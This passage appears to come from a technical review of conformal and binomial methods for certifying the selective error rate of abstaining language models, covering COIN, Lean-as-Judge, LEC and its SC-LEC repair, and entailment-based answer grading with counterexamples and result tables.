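COIN uses an *uncertainty* score, which is low when the model is confident, so its threshold $t$ is a maximum. For multiple-choice questions, the default score is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the options. For open questions, it is *semantic entropy*. The model answers ten times, the system groups answers with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero if all ten answers agree.

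For each candidate $t$, COIN counts the calibration answers with uncertainty at most $t$, counts how many of them are wrong and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound $U_\delta(t)$. It then picks

$$\hat t=\sup\{t:\ U_\delta(t')\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } t'\le t\}.$$

The model answers a new question if the question's uncertainty is at most $\hat t$. A variant replaces the exact bound with Hoeffding's, which is quicker to compute but looser.

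Wang and colleagues argue that this needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because the risk typically rises with $t$. They prove in the appendix that, at a fixed $t$, the number of errors is binomial and both bounds are valid. The appendix doesn't include a proof of the final guarantee for $\hat t$, which depends on the labels.

Fixed-sequence testing supplies the missing proof, because the formula amounts to testing from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives essentially the same rule for image classification and states the guarantee without assuming that the risk is monotone. COIN's conclusion therefore holds for the formula, but because of the stopping rule rather than the typical shape of the risk.

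A developer has to start at a threshold loose enough to accept a useful number of questions, and has to choose it before seeing the calibration labels. The rule as written starts at the strictest threshold that accepts anything, where the system answers only one calibration question. Even if that answer is right, the bound on the error rate is 95%, so the rule fails immediately and the system declines every question.

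In their section on implementation, Wang and colleagues also describe a different rule, which selects the largest $t$ whose own bound is at most α, even if stricter thresholds failed. This is the repeated checking from the example with 59, 93 and 124 answers, which issued false certificates 9.3% of the time at a nominal 5%. The true risk in that example was the same at every threshold, so the rule can be invalid even when the risk never falls as $t$ rises.

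The experiments used 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all of them now old. A trivia answer counted as right if a sentence-similarity model scored it above 0.7 against the reference. The researchers split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half with δ = 5% and tested on the other. The average error rates among answered questions for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, were:

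| Target | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| 19% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| 23% | 16.5% | 19.1% |

On CommonsenseQA, the model is wrong 16.5% of the time when it answers every question, so targets of 19% and above require no abstention. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, the error rates at the 15% target fell to 13.1% and 10.2%, because smaller samples require a wider margin. These averages are consistent with the guarantee but are a weak test of it, because they don't show how often individual splits exceed the target.

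Wang and colleagues also measured power, the share of right answers that the system keeps. At the 15% target on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B, COIN scored 0.85, which means it answered at least roughly 83% of the questions. Conformal Alignment, the batch method from Gui and colleagues, scored 0.49. But Wang and colleagues set a split's power to zero whenever the error rate on the test half exceeds the target. Conformal Alignment limits the error rate only on average, so it can exceed the target in about half of the splits even when it works as designed. Those zeros may explain much of the gap between the two methods.

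The same scoring explains how a tighter bound can score lower. With Vicuna-13B at a 25% target, the Hoeffding variant scored 0.92 and the Clopper-Pearson version 0.79. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, so the Clopper-Pearson version must have kept at least as many right answers in every split. Only zeros can have lowered its score, so its error rate must have exceeded the target on at least 13% of the test halves. A valid certificate would produce about the same figure. The test half is as noisy as the calibration half, so a rule whose true risk exceeds the target in only 5% of splits would exceed it on the test sample in about 12%.

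### A certificate for answers backed by formal proofs

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji et al., 2026) compares the union bound with a development set on the same problems. Its system uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to decide which answers to trust. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the system groups those that give the same final answer. A second model, the *formalizer*, translates the four most common answers into Lean statements, which the system tries to prove.

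A Lean proof does not guarantee that an answer is correct, because the Lean statement may misstate the problem. In a manual audit of 45 examples, the researchers found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original problem, after weighting by type. Proofs were still informative when most of the 32 solutions agreed with them. When proved answers made up at least three quarters of the solutions, the leading proved answer was right 96% of the time, compared with 20% when they made up less than a quarter.

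The answering rule therefore sets thresholds on three quantities: the share of solutions whose answer reached a well-formed Lean statement, the share whose answer has a proof, and the lead of the proved answer over the strongest unproved alternative. The developer chooses from a grid of 125 threshold combinations, with a target selective risk of 15% and δ of 5%. In the union-bound version, the developer tests all 125 combinations on 151 calibration problems, each at δ/125, or 0.04%. In the other version, the developer picks one combination using 76 development problems and tests it once on the 151 calibration problems at the full 5%. The guarantee holds in both versions because the grid is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels and the development problems are independent of the calibration problems.

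The researchers repeated the random split 20 times with each of three formalizers:

| Formalizer | Problems with a proof | Certified with union bound | Certified with development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The binomial calculation explains the first row. At δ/125, certifying a 15% error limit requires 49 accepted answers with no errors. The weakest formalizer finds proofs for only about 42 of 151 problems, so the union bound would typically fail even if every proved answer were right. With a development set, certification requires only 19 accepted answers with no errors, 30 with one error, or 40 with two. The system accepted about 21% of problems, or 32 of 151, so certification would usually succeed with one error and fail with two. With the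 8B Goedel formalizer, coverage rose to about 48%, and 98% of the accepted answers were right.

The comparison somewhat favours the development set, because the union-bound version could have added the 76 development problems to its calibration set. The δ of 5% applies across all calibration sets, including those that yield no certificate. For example, a rule with a true risk of 16% would rarely pass, but every certificate it obtained would be false.

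A 15% target also requires little abstention. Bourigault and colleagues report that the most common of the 32 answers is right on 91% of all problems, without using Lean. That would mean about 14 errors in 151 problems, which gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 14%. A majority vote could therefore usually get the same certificate while answering every question. The Lean-based rule would be more useful at a target such as 5%, which majority voting on every problem fails to meet. But certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 59 accepted calibration answers, even with a development set. At 48% coverage, 151 problems supply about 72, so a single error would prevent certification.

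## A threshold rule and its counterexample

The tests in the previous section give high-probability guarantees, but their safety margins reduce coverage. In *LEC* (short for "linear expectation constraints"), Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) tried to keep more answers by guaranteeing selective risk only on average. In November 2026, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* showed by an exact calculation that LEC's threshold rule can miss its target, and proposed a repair. Zhiyuan Wang, Xiaoshuang Shi and Kaidi Xu co-wrote both papers.

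### Selective risk as a running total

Suppose a developer sorts twelve calibration answers from most to least confident. The first four are right, the next two wrong, the next four right and the last two wrong. The target error rate is 20%.

| Answers accepted | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
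| Running total | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Accepting five answers meets the target, accepting six to nine does not, and accepting ten meets it again. The running total in the last row falls by 0.2 for every right answer and rises by 0.8 for every wrong one. It is zero or negative exactly when the selective risk is at most 20%.

The same works for a whole population. Let $A=1$ if the system answers and $W=1$ if the model's answer is wrong, as before. Selective risk is $\mathbb{E}[AW]/\mathbb{E}[A]$, and multiplying by the coverage $\mathbb{E}[A]$ gives

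$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[AW]}{\mathbb{E}[A]}\le\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[A(W-\alpha)]\le 0,$$

provided the system answers at least sometimes. The quantity $A(W-\alpha)$ is the *linear loss*. A newly accepted right answer contributes $-\alpha$ and a newly accepted wrong one $1-\alpha$, so the loss can move either way as the threshold loosens. Conformal risk control needs a loss that moves in only one direction.

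LEC sums the linear loss over the calibration set at every possible threshold and picks the loosest threshold where the total is −1 or less. If $k$ of the $m$ accepted answers are wrong, this condition is $(k+1)/m\le\alpha$, so the rule counts one extra error. In the running example with 600 answers and a 10% target, it allows 59 errors, while the Clopper-Pearson bound allows 47 even at a single fixed threshold. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% target, LEC kept 72% of the right answers, compared with 62% for a rule based on Clopper-Pearson.

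### Where the proof fails

LEC's proof assumes that, at the chosen threshold, the new question has the same expected loss as a calibration question. But the rule chooses that threshold using the calibration labels and not the new question's label. The threshold tends to fall where the calibration answers happen to be accurate, so new answers with similar scores are wrong more often. The proof for the joint error rate avoids this problem by comparing the chosen threshold with one fitted to all the questions, including the new one. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, so it cannot accept more errors. With the linear loss, a stricter threshold can increase the loss, so the comparison fails. LEC's proof for a system of two models has the same error.

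The claimed guarantee can fail badly. Suppose the confidence score is unrelated to correctness and 40% of answers are wrong at every threshold. With a 20% target, LEC answers some questions whenever the five most confident calibration answers are all right, which happens in $0.6^5$, or 7.8%, of calibration sets. Whatever threshold it then picks, its selective risk on new questions is 40%, twice the target, and a larger calibration set doesn't change that.

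No rule that ever answers can meet the target here, just as none can for a model whose answers are all wrong. A method therefore has to assume that a safe threshold exists or find one with a test that has a small probability of failing.

### The exact counterexample

The published counterexample is less extreme, but safe thresholds do exist in it, so a good rule could have met the target. The target is again 20%. Whether an answer is right depends only on its position in the confidence ranking:

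| Position in the ranking | Answers | Selective risk when accepting everything down to here | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | All right | 0% | −0.02 |
| 10–20% | All wrong | 50% | 0.06 |
| 20–60% | All right | 16.7% | −0.02 |
| 60–100% | All wrong | 50% | 0.30 |

Accepting the top 12.5% or less is safe, and so is accepting between 50% and 62.5%. Everything else exceeds the target.

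Suppose the developer's 25 calibration questions are split 2, 3, 10 and 10 across the four bands, close to the expected numbers. The running total is −0.4 after the first band, 2.0 after the second and 0 after the third. It never reaches −1, so the system abstains on everything.

Now suppose the bands contain 3, 1, 13 and 8. The total falls to −2.4 after the third band and is still −1.6 after the first wrong answer in the fourth, so the rule accepts 18 answers. On average, that puts the threshold 64.4% of the way down the ranking, where selective risk is 22.4%. The rule tends to answer when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors, and having so few errors also makes it stop too late.

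*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* sums over all 3,276 ways 25 questions can fall into the four bands, weighting each by its probability. LEC gives answers after 46.0% of calibration sets, and its coverage averaged over all sets is 26.0%. The expected linear loss is 0.00208, though it should be at most zero, and the selective risk is 20.8%. Reading LEC's formula literally raises the selective risk to 25.0%, because the supremum can be the calibration score just after the last one that passed.

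### Dividing the slack by coverage

An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, but the linear loss hides how large an excess can get. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\text{selective risk}=\alpha+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(W-\alpha)]}{\text{coverage}}.$$

If a method only shows that the expected linear loss is at most some slack $\beta$, selective risk can be as high as $\alpha+\beta/\text{coverage}$. For example, a slack of 0.006 allows six extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions, enough to raise selective risk by one percentage point if the model answers 600 of the questions, or by 20 points if it answers only 30.

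LEC's results on real questions fit this pattern. In its original experiments on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, with about 5,000 and 4,000 calibration questions, the average error rate stayed within the target. For example, it was 4.97% at a 5% target on CommonsenseQA with OpenChat-3.5. In the later paper's experiments, LEC's error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, mostly by very little. The largest excess came with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at a 5% target, where the model answered only 2.6% of questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. The slack there was 0.0006. With thousands of calibration questions and high coverage, LEC's threshold is a reasonable estimate of where the error rate reaches the target, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate stays within it.

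### Measuring how far the threshold moves

Angelopoulos handles losses that rise and fall by measuring the *stability* of the calibration rule. The analysis compares the threshold fitted to all $n+1$ examples, including the new one, with the $n+1$ thresholds fitted with one example left out each time. If leaving an example out raises its expected loss by at most $\beta$, and the rule fitted to all the examples has an expected loss of at most $\alpha-\beta$, then the rule used in practice, fitted to $n$ examples, has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. The theorem assumes only exchangeable data and a rule that ignores the order of the examples.

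For selective classification, Angelopoulos adds $\alpha$ to the linear loss, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and proves that one can take

$$\beta=\frac{2\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of ranks by which removing one example moves the threshold. If $K = 3$, then with 1,000 examples and a 10% target, $\beta$ is about 0.005.

The paper then concludes that selective risk is at most $\alpha+\beta$, without dividing $\beta$ by coverage. This is false in general. For the model that is wrong 40% of the time at every threshold, with a 20% target and 10,000 calibration questions, the threshold stays near the top of the ranking and moves little, so $\beta$ is below 0.01. The paper's bound is therefore below 21%, but the true selective risk is 40%.

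The paper's method for bounding $K$ also fails. It counts the ranks at which removing one answer could change whether the running error rate meets the target, but the threshold can jump across many ranks where the removal doesn't change this. Suppose the ranking has 10 right answers, then 10 wrong, then 30 right, and only wrong ones after that. At a 20% target, the rule accepts the first 50. Removing one right answer pushes the error rate at rank 50 above 20%, so the threshold moves back 38 ranks to rank 12, while the formula gives seven.

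Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ by resampling the calibration data and says this estimate still lacks a proof. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy on the answered images was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above with one. For a developer, the resampled $\beta$ divided by coverage is a useful warning sign. A large value means the threshold depends heavily on a few examples, but a small one doesn't certify anything.

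### Paying for a fixed list of thresholds

A developer can also fix a list of $m$ thresholds in advance and add a penalty for choosing among them. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that for independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the ordinary conformal rule exceeds its target by at most

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

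on average, provided the last threshold on the list is safe. With 100 thresholds, $D$ is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration examples, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.008 for 50,000. They also show that, for some losses, the ordinary rule really does exceed its target by an amount of this order. Those worst cases needn't be ones that a confidence threshold can produce, so the penalty may be larger than question answering requires.

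For selective risk, the excess is again $D$ divided by coverage. With 1,000 examples and 50% coverage, the guaranteed limit is more than 11 percentage points above the target. Lowering the target for the linear loss by $D$ removes the excess, but only if the last threshold on the list has an expected linear loss of $-D$ or less. Abstaining on everything has a linear loss of exactly zero and so doesn't qualify. The developer needs to know of a threshold at which

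$$\text{coverage}\times(\alpha-\text{selective risk})\ge D.$$

With a 10% target and 1,000 examples, even a threshold with no errors would have to answer 56% of questions to qualify. With a 5% target, no threshold qualifies. By comparison, testing the same 100 thresholds with a union bound and $\delta$ = 5% certifies a 10% error limit from 73 error-free answers, and it doesn't require knowing a safe threshold beforehand.

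Aldirawi and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data and on finding objects in photographs. In the photographs, the measured loss exceeded the 33% target in about 48% of random splits without the correction and about 1% with it. They didn't establish that the required safe threshold existed for the photographs. Their penalty is useful for losses that a simple binomial test cannot handle, but binomial tests are the better choice for right-or-wrong answers.

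### A guarantee only in the limit

In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) accept a threshold only if the running total also passes at every stricter threshold. This keeps the rule from selecting an isolated threshold that passes by luck. They prove that selective risk approaches the target or falls below it as the calibration set grows without limit, as long as coverage doesn't shrink to zero. They state plainly that the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of questions.

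The printed rule has a more basic problem, similar to COIN's. It requires the average linear loss over the calibration set to be below $-(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$ at every threshold, starting with the one that accepts a single answer. If that answer is right, the average is $-\alpha/n$, which isn't low enough for any target below about 50%. The rule therefore declines every question unless several top scores tie.

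In the main results, it nevertheless answers 43–62% of questions at a 15% error target, on conversational questions (CoQA) and medical multiple choice (MedMCQA). The experiments must have used a different rule. The reported spread is also hard to explain. On CoQA with 1,000 calibration questions, the error rate had a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the error rates followed a bell curve, about a third of the splits would exceed 15%, but only 13% reportedly did.

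Making each question's loss monotone, rather than the average loss, would restore an exact guarantee. But each question's loss would then be its largest value over all stricter thresholds, including those that reject the question. A right answer would count as 0 instead of $-\alpha$, so it could no longer offset an error, and the total could never fall below zero. Until someone publishes a corrected rule and repeats the experiments, developers have little reason to use either version.

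### Expanding from a certified threshold

The repair in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, called SC-LEC, first finds a threshold that is safe with room to spare, the *anchor*. It then loosens that threshold by a limited number of ranks. The procedure splits the data into separate parts for three steps:

1. The first part supplies 20 candidate thresholds, using only the confidence scores.
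2. The second part supplies labels for computing an upper bound on the expected linear loss of each candidate, with a union bound over all 20. If the bound for some candidate is $-\eta$, with $\eta$ above zero, that candidate can serve as the anchor with a certified *margin* of $\eta$. By default, the developer takes the candidate with the largest margin.
3. On the third part, the rule checks the anchor and the next $h$ calibration scores below it in confidence. It picks the loosest threshold at which the running total is zero or less.

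The margin determines $h$. With $n$ questions in the third part, a new question falls among the $h$ ranks beyond the anchor with probability at most $h/(n+1)$. In the worst case every such answer is wrong and costs $1-\alpha$. The anchor contributes $-\eta$ or less, so the expected linear loss cannot be positive if

$$(1-\alpha)h\le(n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q).$$

The small correction $q$ allows for the chance that the anchor fails on the third part. In one run on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B, $\eta$ was 0.0806, $n$ was 2,738 and the target was 20%, which gives $h$ = 275. The expansion could therefore add at most about ten percentage points of coverage.

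This direct version is called SC-D. A second version, SC-S, uses a stability argument instead. With the default settings and targets up to one third, SC-D answers every question that SC-S answers from the same anchor, so developers can ignore SC-S.

The guarantee combines the two kinds. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the first two parts of the data, selective risk *averaged over the third part* is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee doesn't limit the risk of the particular threshold the developer ends up with. The paper also considers a model that is wrong 40% of the time at every threshold. If certification succeeds by luck, the certificate is false and each answer the model gives still has a 40% chance of being wrong.

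In the four-band counterexample, SC-D is given the top 10% as a known safe anchor. With only 25 calibration questions, it cannot expand beyond that anchor, so it keeps the 10% and makes no errors.

### What SC-LEC certified on real questions

The experiments tested four Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and TriviaQA without supporting documents, with $\delta$ = 5%. The table shows coverage and selective risk for two of the models over 100 random splits at a 20% target. The last column gives results for exact binomial tests of 20 thresholds with a union bound, using the same total number of labels as SC-D.

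| Dataset and model | Error rate without abstention | Anchor alone | SC-D | Union-bound tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6% | 58.9% / 5.6% | 67.2% / 8.0% | 94.9% / 17.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% | 99.9% / 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 80.6% / 4.1% | 92.8% / 7.8% | 99.6% / 10.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% | 99.6% / 4.6% |
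| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 27.9% / 15.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 57.7% / 16.9% |

Both Qwen2.5 models already meet the target on the multiple-choice datasets without abstaining, so SC-D did not need to decline any questions there. The expansion did work as designed. On CommonsenseQA with the 32B model, 23.4% of the answers it added were wrong, which is more than the target allows, but the anchor's error rate was far enough below the target to keep the combined rate within it.

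Much of the lost coverage comes from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. With the 32B model, choosing the loosest passing candidate instead raised coverage from 77.5% to almost 100% on CommonsenseQA and from 39.0% to 53.2% on TriviaQA. A developer using SC-LEC should therefore use the loosest passing candidate, and should decide to do so before looking at the labels.

TriviaQA was much harder to certify. At targets of 5% and 10%, SC-D answered no questions with any of the four models. The union-bound tests answered 3% to 29% of questions at the 10% target. At 20%, a usable anchor existed in only 2 of 100 splits for Qwen2.5-7B and 28 for Qwen3-8B.

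The scores separated right from wrong answers about as well on TriviaQA as on CommonsenseQA, so poor ranking doesn't explain this difference. The margin is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the selective risk, and models that get about half of all questions wrong have only a small region of reliable answers. Accounting for statistical uncertainty then removes much of the remaining margin. With Qwen2.5-32B at a 20% target, the confidence bound reduced the average measured margin from 0.039 to 0.017.

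The union-bound tests had higher coverage than SC-D in 51 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, and equal coverage in three, where neither method answered any questions. In the other six, all on ARC-Challenge, the tests trailed by less than 0.3 percentage points, with nearly every question answered. SC-D used the default anchor, so a better anchor would narrow the gap. But the tests certify the threshold that the developer deploys, and SC-LEC does not. For a single system with right-or-wrong labels and independent calibration questions, the tests are the better choice.

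## Judging free-form answers by textual entailment

A certified error rate includes only the errors that the correctness rule labels as errors. If the rule accepts false answers during calibration, the certified rate is too low. Rejecting true answers makes the system decline questions it could have answered. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a free-form answer can be correct in many wordings. Lee and colleagues therefore judged answers by *textual entailment*, which holds between two sentences when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second.

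### Several ways to mark one answer

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the question is who plays Draco Malfoy. The reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies", and the model Alpaca-7B replied "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton". The table shows the marks for this reply and for an invented wrong reply that names Daniel Radcliffe.

| Correctness rule | Tom Felton | Daniel Radcliffe |
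|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong |
| Word recall of at least 0.5 | Wrong (0.45) | Wrong (0.36) |
| Word F1 of at least 0.25 | Right (0.50) | Right (0.40) |
| Entailment | Right, if Tom is known to be Thomas Andrew | Wrong |
| Human | Right | Wrong |

Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found the cutoffs suitable for TriviaQA, where the reference is usually just a name. If the reference here were "Tom Felton", recall would be 1 for the right reply and 0 for the wrong one. But it would also be 1 for "It was not Tom Felton".

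A model judge reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then gives a verdict. It can use background knowledge, such as an actor's full name, but its verdicts depend on which model and prompt are used.

Lee and colleagues require the reply to entail the reference, so it may add details but not leave any out. The added details can be false. "Tom Felton, a Canadian, plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies" still entails the reference, although Felton is English. A certificate based on this rule therefore doesn't limit false statements that go beyond the reference.

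Their examples are also more lenient than the definition. In one, the reference answer gives 25 December 2008 as the release date of a film about Benjamin Button. They count a reply with only the year as correct, although the year doesn't entail the day.

### A score that lets neutral answers pass

Human labels are expensive, so Lee and colleagues also use an entailment classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa. For each pair of sentences it gives probabilities of entailment, contradiction and *neutral*, which means that the first sentence settles nothing about the second. Their automatic score is

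$$f_E = 1-\Pr(\text{contradiction}).$$

This score measures only the absence of contradiction, so a reply can score high without entailment. The reply "Draco Malfoy is a pupil at Hogwarts" omits the name of the actor who plays him, but if the classifier gives it 3% entailment, 95% neutral and 2% contradiction, its score is 0.98. A correct reply with a 5% probability of contradiction scores lower, at 0.95.

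Human labels, not the score, define the certified error rate. But the score makes the automatic labels less useful, because a cutoff high enough to exclude evasive replies also excludes many correct ones. The probability of entailment would fit the stated rule better, though it would penalise replies that people accept despite a missing detail.

### Combining human and automatic labels

The algorithm uses two sets of questions with reference answers. People have labelled the model's replies only in the smaller set. For each candidate confidence threshold, the algorithm takes the replies that the system would give and labels the unlabelled ones automatically. A reply passes if $f_E$ is at least some cutoff $\tau_E$. The replies that pass form what Lee and colleagues call the *entailment set* of the reference.

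Among the replies that the system gives, the true error rate is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong})=\Pr(\text{wrong, passes})-\Pr(\text{right, fails})+\Pr(\text{fails}).$$

In the running example, the system gives 600 answers, 60 of them wrong. Suppose the automatic rule fails 90 answers, 40 of which are right, and passes 10 wrong answers. The equation then gives 10 − 40 + 90 = 60 wrong answers.

The algorithm bounds each term separately:

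1. It uses the human labels to choose the lowest cutoff $\tau_E$ at which the rate of wrong replies that pass is at most $\varepsilon_E$, with a binomial bound. Raising the cutoff can only reduce this rate.
2. It uses the same human labels to compute a lower bound on the rate of right replies that fail.
3. It uses the unlabelled set to compute an upper bound on the rate of all replies that fail.

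A small $\varepsilon_E$ tightens the first term but makes more replies fail, so the algorithm tries five values and divides the failure probability among them. It also computes an ordinary binomial bound from the human labels alone, then averages the two results, weighted by the sizes of the two sets. Both results are upper bounds on the same error rate, and the proof already requires them to hold simultaneously, so the algorithm could use the smaller one instead of a looser average.

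The outer search for the confidence threshold is Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search, so the proof has the same gap as theirs. The second step adds a similar gap, because it reuses the human labels that the algorithm used to choose the cutoff $\tau_E$. Either a separate set of labels or a bound that covers all possible cutoffs would fix this.

### Two confidence scores

Lee and colleagues consider two confidence scores. One is the probability that the model assigns to its whole reply. The other is *self-consistency*, the average of $f_E$ between the model's main reply and several sampled ones. Because $f_E$ accepts neutral pairs, vague samples count as agreement here too.

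The algorithm calibrates three selection rules, each with a third of the failure probability. Two of the rules use one score each, and the third requires a reply to exceed a threshold on both scores. If several rules meet the target, the algorithm picks the one with the highest certified error rate, on the assumption that this rule answers the most questions. It could instead compare the rules' coverage directly, since measuring coverage needs no labels.

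If no rule meets the target, the algorithm returns the rule with the lowest bound it found. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, the certificate applies to that bound, not the target, so a developer who asks for 25% may get a system certified at 31%.

### Results on Natural Questions

The experiments used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a 25% target and δ = 2%. People labelled 4,595 replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B. Both models are now obsolete, so the comparison between methods matters more than the coverage figures. The semi-supervised runs used 10,000 unlabelled replies and three quarters of the human labels available for calibration. The last column is the reported error rate divided by coverage.

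| Model | Labels for calibration | Confidence score | Coverage | Reported error rate | Error rate / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Exact match | Self-consistency | 53% | 9.1% | 17% |
| | Human only | Self-consistency | 86% | 22.1% | 26% |
| | Human and automatic | Self-consistency | 78% | 17.9% | 23% |
| | Human and automatic | Chosen by algorithm | 73% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Alpaca-7B | Exact match | Self-consistency | 26% | 5.5% | 21% |
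| | Human only | Self-consistency | 41% | 9.8% | 24% |
| | Human and automatic | Self-consistency | 32% | 7.0% | 22% |
| | Human and automatic | Chosen by algorithm | 32% | 6.9% | 22% |

Exact match rejected so many correct replies that calibration never reached the 25% target in 100 runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The exact-match rows therefore show the best threshold the search found, which is not certified to meet that target.

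The error rates that Lee and colleagues report as selective risk look like joint error rates. With Alpaca-7B and human labels only, about 2,400 labelled calibration replies lay above the final threshold. If only 9.8% of them had been wrong, the bound would have been about 12%, and the search would have continued to a looser threshold. Dividing 9.8% by coverage gives 24%, about where a search with a 25% limit should stop. The same division gives plausible values in the other rows. This reading would also explain why Lee and colleagues found the error rates surprisingly far below the target, especially for Alpaca-7B. If it is right, their plots over 100 random splits, in which the error rate stays below 25%, do not test the guarantee for selective risk.

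The automatic labels brought no visible benefit. With self-consistency as the confidence score, calibrating on human labels alone gave 86% and 41% coverage, compared with 78% and 32% with 10,000 automatic labels added. The human-only runs used a third more human labels, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo that narrows the binomial margin by less than half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues report a closer result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 75% against 73%, because they average the human-only method over both confidence scores, and the reply's probability was a weaker score than self-consistency.

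### Calibrating the matching rule

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a simpler correction. Their automatic rule counts a reply as a match, and therefore as right, if its similarity to the reference is at least a cutoff $\beta$. Every truly wrong reply either fails this test or is a *false match*, so

$$\text{true error rate}\le\text{false-match rate}+\text{measured error rate}.$$

This is Lee and colleagues' equation without the subtracted term. It needs one fewer bound, but it counts every correct answer that fails the entailment check as an error.

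Raising $\beta$ can only remove false matches, so conformal risk control applies. With $n$ replies that people have checked, the rule is to pick the smallest $\beta$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{wrong replies with similarity at least }\beta\}}{n+1}\le\alpha_m,$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the allowed false-match rate. The printed formula in the paper instead sums all replies that fail to match. That sum grows as $\beta$ rises, so the smallest acceptable $\beta$ would be the loosest cutoff available, at which every reply matches. The surrounding argument and the reported numbers fit the rule given here.

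The researchers checked 100 replies by hand for each dataset. On TriviaQA, word recall with a cutoff of 0.5 produced no mistakes, which limits the average rate of false matches to 1/101, or about 1%. On Temporal Sequences, where replies are often long, recall produced 13 mistakes and F1 produced 45. They then asked Gemini Pro to rate similarity instead. With a cutoff of 7, there were four mistakes, for a limit of 5/101, or about 5%.

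A certified joint error rate of 5% on Temporal Sequences therefore means a true joint error rate of at most about 10%. This bound holds only on average over the hand-checked samples. Four false matches in 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an actual false-match rate of almost 9%. For selective risk, the correction is again divided by coverage, so at 30% coverage a 5% false-match rate could add 17 percentage points to the risk.

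In an appendix to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) propose choosing the confidence threshold and the matching cutoff together from one calibration set. Their loss counts an error when the system gives a reply that fails to match. Loosening the matching rule always reduces this loss, and a rule that accepts every reply reduces it to zero. The guarantee therefore limits measured errors but not true ones, since the calculation uses no human labels.

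### How judge errors distort a certificate

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 relied on automatic judges to assess correctness. Only 14 of those 61 validated the judge against human labels.

Exact match is usually too strict. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that both exact match and F1 underestimate how well models answer. To save calls, the paper uses a model judge only for replies that fail exact match. Overlap measures can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the cutoff. Ilia and Aziz found that ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, was among the best judges of Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA replies with a cutoff of 0.1 but only middling with 0.3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025)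 found the same sensitivity to cutoffs. It also found that model judges agreed better with people and that the length of a reply did not distort their judgments.

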